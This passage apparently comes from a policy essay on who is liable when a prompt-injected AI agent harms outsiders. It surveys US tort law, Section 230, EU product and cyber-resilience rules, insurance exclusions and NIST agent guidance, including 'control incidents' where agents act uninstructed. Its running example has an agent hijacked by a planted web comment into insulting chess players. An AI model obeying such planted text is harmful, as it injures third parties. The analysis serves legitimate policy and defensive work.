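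Negligence does not require intent. A chess player would have to show that the bookseller owed him a duty of care, that she took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. By that test the bookseller was negligent, because she would not spend $5 to prevent $20 of harm to others.

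But she may have owed the chess players no duty. Courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for failing to stop another's wrongdoing, and they often award nothing for distress or financial loss unless there was also an injury or property damage. Lichtman and Posner criticised an American decision that questioned whether internet providers owe any care to "strangers", meaning users of other providers. Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, Rustad and Koenig (2005) argued that courts had stretched it to shield internet providers from all such claims, and proposed a limited duty to remove or block continuing wrongs. It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the harmful message.

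Some newer American rules favour victims. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers an agent's owner, its vendor and the model provider, but they can still argue that the attacker was to blame or that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a teenage user. The parties later settled, and the case did not concern harm to an outsider.

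In the European Union, victims will soon have a stronger claim against the companies that make agents. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. People who never bought or used the product can claim too. A company cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that an attacker exploited the defect. The vendor and the provider of a defective model inside the vendor's product may both have to pay, but the bookseller, who only uses the product, does not.

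The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A chess player could claim if a hijacked agent wiped his family photos, but not if it tricked him out of $500 or only insulted him. A court would also have to decide when an agent is defective, which is difficult because developers cannot yet make any model resist every planted instruction.

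The EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims to make products secure before they cause harm. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and to give a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. One of them directly protects outsiders by requiring products to do as little harm as possible to the availability of services on other devices or networks. This would cover an agent that floods a website with traffic, but not one that sends forty insults. The act mainly covers products that people buy or install, so it may not cover an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers.

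Insurers could charge owners less if they take precautions, but only if owners face claims to insure against. One planted text might also hijack thousands of insured agents on the same day, and an insurer cannot spread a risk that hits all its customers at once. Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers refused to provide much cover against computer viruses for this reason. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A bookseller whose policy has that clause would have to pay a successful claim herself.

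### What NIST has issued

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST listed nine questions for respondents to prioritise if they were short of time. Its question about people who aren't using the agent was not among them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 80 substantive comments.

NIST has since published several documents on agents, none of them binding. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong system of identification, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. On 9 November NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage. The draft is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Its main purpose is to give a common vocabulary to people who design,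 develop, deploy, evaluate or govern these systems.

The document that does the most for outsiders is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents. After an incident, they should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

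But the practices are built around "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not treated as the primary cause of such an incident. It could therefore be a control incident if a model insulted the chess players of its own accord, but not if it did so because of the comment on the wholesaler's page, even though the players need somebody to report to in either case.

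Parnes complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. A hijacking could still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidelines. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating those guidelines as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. It does not mention what these groups owe to anyone else.
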